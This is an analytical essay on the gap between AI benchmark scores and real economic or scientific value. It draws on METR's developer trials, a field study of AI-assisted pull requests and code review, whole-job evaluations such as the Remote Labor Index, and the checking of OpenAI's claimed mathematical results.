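Every scale discussed so far uses tasks built to test models. Employers and scientists want to know whether a model that gains 20 points on these tasks will also do more of the work they need. That depends partly on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it does, and partly on what happens to the model's output once other people have to use it.

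### No test of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that researchers treated benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as if a finite collection could stand for vision or language in general. They compare this to the children's book that gave the paper its title, in which Grover, a Sesame Street puppet, visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms hold arbitrary collections of things, and the last door, marked "everything else", leads outside.

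Benchmark scores are hard to generalise to real work because the tasks are not a random sample of it. A pollster can generalise from a thousand voters drawn at random from a list, but nobody has a list of everything people do with language. Benchmark makers instead choose tasks that are available and easy to mark. A high score shows ability at those tasks, but it is only an assumption that this ability carries over to other work.

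James Fodor's *Line Goes Up?* (2025) similarly concludes that benchmark scores do not reliably indicate language models' general cognitive ability, partly because models do worse on altered questions. Such evidence becomes outdated quickly as models improve, whereas the sampling problem remains. Even in 2024, altering school mathematics problems lowered the best models' scores much less than those of weaker models.

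Psychologists have two standard checks on whether a test measures what it should. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and scores on tests of different abilities should correlate less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt's study of 61 models shows why both are needed. After equal preparation, the benchmarks agreed more closely, which supports convergent validity, but a single factor explained most of the variation in scores. If a test of mathematics and a test of common sense rank models almost identically, it's hard to say that either measures its intended ability in particular.

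Many benchmark papers don't run these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 articles from leading conferences, found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The others may still describe good benchmarks, but readers can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

### Cheap tests and messy work

Researchers at Epoch AI have offered an explanation for why benchmarks are such poor measures of economic value, and it does not require anyone to have gamed the tests. People who worked on language models in 2016 did not expect them to do paid work any time soon, so they built simple, cheap tests that would separate the weak models of the day. Progress then came faster than they had expected. If the researchers are right, more ambitious tests should narrow the gap between scores and usefulness.

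This explains the old benchmarks better than the new ones. Even SWE-bench, which uses real bugs, favours tasks that a program can grade, and those tasks also suit reinforcement learning best.

Models can do much worse on real work than on benchmarks without the scores exaggerating the speed of progress. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that moving from benchmarks to real work imposes a "messiness tax", which may reduce a model's time horizon by a constant factor. If the horizon on test tasks is *H*, the horizon on messy tasks would be *cH*, with *c* below 1. Suppose *H* doubles every four months and *c* is one tenth. The horizon on messy tasks then lags the benchmark horizon by log₂ 10 × 4, or about 13 months, but grows at the same rate. Scores would exaggerate the speed of progress only if *c* were shrinking, for instance because developers were increasingly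 training their models towards the tests.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, compared models' progress on tidier and messier tasks. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but there was little sign that they were improving more slowly on them. This supports the view that messiness lowers performance by a constant amount, but only over a narrow range of messiness, because even the messier tasks in METR's set were much tidier than most jobs.

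### What happened when programmers used AI

METR has also measured the effect of AI on people's work directly. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's report on a second trial (2026). Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

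The trial tested early-2025 tools with people who knew their own code extremely well, so it provides little evidence about beginners or later models. The finding that participants held mistaken beliefs about their productivity may be more lasting, because much of the evidence on AI and productivity comes from asking people.

The second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

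METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

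A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to one hour each, saving 18 hours out of 100. If he leaves those two out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

The first trial had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant writes that he held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and that large open-ended projects didn't fit the format. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks people submit, but those tasks may not be typical of their work.

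*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to estimate how much of the speedup was missed because of selection. The overall speedup in the data is about 6%, rising to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large effects. Even a correction several times the size of the original estimate would leave developers far from twice as fast. METR thinks it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

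A gain in speed can also overstate the gain in value. A programmer with an agent may produce ten small tools in an afternoon, none of which would have been worth writing by hand. In a later survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about gains in speed and in the value of the work, but warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

### Code that passes the tests

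Code that passes automatic tests can still need a lot of work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from the first trial. METR had read the task descriptions and was confident that they didn't depend on private information. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found none of it ready to add to the projects as it stood. It typically lacked tests or documentation, or didn't meet the projects' style standards.

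METR followed this up in March 2026 with a larger check on SWE-bench Verified. Project maintainers judged that about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR allowed for inconsistency among the reviewers. This problem is separate from the benchmark's faulty tasks.

Zero out of 18 understates how useful the fixes are, and 38% overstates it. A working fix that needs twenty minutes of tidying may still save a programmer an hour. But how the fixes are marked matters to anyone who reads a benchmark score as the share of a programmer's tasks that a model can take over.

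### Twice as many changes, twice as much to review

The most detailed field study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), follows one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer announced a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The study uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

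| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The raw increase in output is 2.09-fold. To estimate AI's part in it, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

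Engineers do not appear to have reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Pull requests grew larger, and output rose when each developer started using AI instead of jumping when the target was announced. New features and bug fixes grew at least as fast as routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These findings do not show what the added code was worth, as He and colleagues point out.

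The strain appeared in code review. Pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so there were twice as many per reviewer. The company coped by handing most reviewing to software. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes within two weeks. These figures wouldn't show slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

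Something similar may be happening outside companies. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people write with AI help in the open-source projects it examines are closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code submitted about two thirds of them.

The company in He and colleagues' study was a favourable setting for AI, with unlimited access to the tools, so its gains are more likely to be near the top of the range than typical. Adoption raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

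The study can't show whether higher-scoring models caused the rise in output. Three new Claude models came out during the period, and developers praised two of them as large advances. The researchers looked for a jump in output after each release, then repeated the analysis with an invented release in August 2025, when no new model had appeared. They found as large an effect for the invented release as for the real ones. Output was rising throughout the period, and the data can't separate the effect of better models from that of more practice with them.

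### From code to products

More code is useful only if it ends up in software people want. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

A rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law shows how a bottleneck could produce such figures. If coding takes a share *s* of the work on a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of

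1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8).

This equals 1.3 when *s* is about 0.36. So the two figures are consistent if writing code is a little over a third of the work and the rest is tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%.

The same figures would also appear if much of the new code were poor or pointless. The flat downloads don't settle whether it is, because people have limited time for new software and good programs could go unused too.

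### Whole jobs

Some researchers avoid these complications by giving an AI system a complete job and asking whether a client or colleague would accept the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's.

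Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the agent Manus did best in the first results, with 2.5% of its projects acceptable to a reasonable client. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 1.3%, and one of the researchers told The Washington Post (2026) that "the trend lines are there". But with 240 projects, the rise from 0.8% to 1.3% is one extra project. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agents were still below 5% by mid-2026 and that the number had barely moved. A score just under 5% would be almost double Manus's 2.5%, but the increase would be from about 6 projects to fewer than 12. These results predate GPT-6 Astra.

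By comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. If that horizon applied to freelance work, it should complete roughly half of the projects. Part of the difference arises because many of the projects involve video, sound or three-dimensional design. Another part comes from all-or-nothing marking, under which a project with many requirements fails if the agent misses one that the client cares about. For example, one agent built a playable browser game but ignored the instruction to give it a brewing theme. Such marking can also hide steady improvement.

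Agents show a similar gap in research between doing parts of the work and doing all of it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation for each. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings, and the papers' own authors, who understood the problems, graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge an answer harshly if it takes a different approach from theirs.

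More recent models haven't closed the gap. In November 2026, Epoch AI's Kelly Hong reported a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its capabilities index. A month earlier, Hong and Greg Burnham had found that leading models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed on the more open-ended parts of a job. A test with a single pass mark doesn't measure how fast models are approaching it, and results from one small research organisation may not apply to the wider economy. Still, this is direct evidence that models with the highest benchmark scores can fall some way short of an ordinary employee.

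Agents sometimes complete open-ended, real-world tasks. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes an agent that built an app and got it accepted into Apple's App Store. Development and submission cost only $25, but the agent used far more tokens checking the app's status. This single success shows that an agent can do the task, but not how often it would succeed.

### Problems with no answer to leak

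If benchmark gains came only from memorised answers and practice on familiar formats, models should not be able to solve problems that nobody has solved. Mathematics has many such problems, and whether a proof is correct does not depend on who found it.

When an AI is said to have solved an open problem, someone has to check that the problem was really open. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search. It had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

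Results in 2026 were much stronger. In February, OpenAI attempted the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge, whose authors had not published their own proofs. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but one OpenAI had been confident about was wrong. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked that result, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

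On 1 August OpenAI released ten more results, each with a proof in Lean, and described them in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians complained that two of the ten reused published ideas without proper credit. That makes those two results less original than they looked, but the problems they solved had still been open.

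The benchmark of 68 open Erdős conjectures, which Bloom helped to build, counts failures as well as successes. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, solving 2 within the budget, and it reportedly solved 5 across all attempts. A low score is to be expected because the benchmark includes only problems that nobody had solved. For the same reason, the two solutions couldn't have leaked beforehand.

### How much of OpenAI's mathematics has anyone checked?

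On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and sorted them into 372 groups of related results. The manuscripts have been only partly checked since then. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings when they came out.

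By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the majority that no computer has verified, which people are finding slow to check. One mathematician told a colleague that the paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor, according to her account in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

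Even a Lean proof needs further checking. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, included a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the code doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen believes the code contains a valid but different solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI's later claim about another Millennium Prize problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, is much harder to assess because the proof runs to 1,147 pages and the company had not published it as of early November.

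The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each of the 372 groups settles one problem, the success rate is about 9%. If only the 42% with Lean proofs are correct, the rate is about 4%, close to Astra's result on the Erdős set. The comparison with Astra is loose because OpenAI chose the problems, and some mathematicians suspect that the model proposed many of them itself.

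Even the lower figure would mean about 150 new results, far too many for contamination to explain. So at least part of the rise in mathematics scores reflects a real gain in ability. This doesn't show a similar gain in work in general, because mathematics is about the easiest subject in which to check answers automatically, which lets models practise it on a huge scale.

### Inflated scores, bottlenecks or slow adoption

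People give three main reasons why scores have risen faster than useful output. The scores may be inflated, because tests are narrower than the work they represent or because developers have trained models to do well on them. Work may pile up at another stage, such as review. Or people and companies may need time to learn to use the AI tools they already have.

Tests of whole jobs support the view that benchmark scores overstate what models can do. In the Remote Labor Index, a judge looks at the agent's work without waiting for other reviewers or for a company to reorganise, so bottlenecks and slow adoption can't explain the rejections. Agents also tend to do well on the clearly specified parts of a job and badly on the rest. This suggests that scores are too high more because the tests are narrow than because models memorised the answers.

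There is good evidence of bottlenecks in software and mathematics, where reviewers can't keep up with the volume of work. But the company in the study by He and colleagues got around its bottleneck by having software do more of the reviewing, with no visible rise in reversed changes. If this proves safe, human review is less of a limit than it looks, though hidden defects could still emerge later, which would mean that the doubling in output overstated the real gain.

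The evidence for slow adoption comes mainly from the same company. Developers' output was about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months with AI and about twice that earlier level after nine. Practice could explain the increase, but the models improved over the same months, and productive developers may use AI more.

A company could distinguish between the three explanations with a randomised trial. It would switch some of its teams to a higher-scoring model, keep the others on the old one, and give half the teams in each group extra reviewers. Both models would stay unchanged for nine months. Experts would grade samples of the work without knowing which model each team had used, and the company would count finished products that customers use. For each explanation, the table gives the effect of switching to the new model if that explanation alone were true.

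| Explanation | Experts' blind grades | Finished products with extra reviewers | Finished products after nine months' practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated scores | no better | no more | no more |
| Bottleneck in review | better | more | no more without extra reviewers |
| Slow adoption | better | no more at first | more |

The blind grades are the most informative measure and the cheapest to collect. They show whether models with higher scores do better work, apart from any queues or habits that might limit the benefit. Epoch AI could give tasks from its own office to models from 2024 and 2025 as well as the latest ones, and have its staff grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the grades rose along with the models' index scores, the tests would be exaggerating how good the models are but not how fast they are improving.
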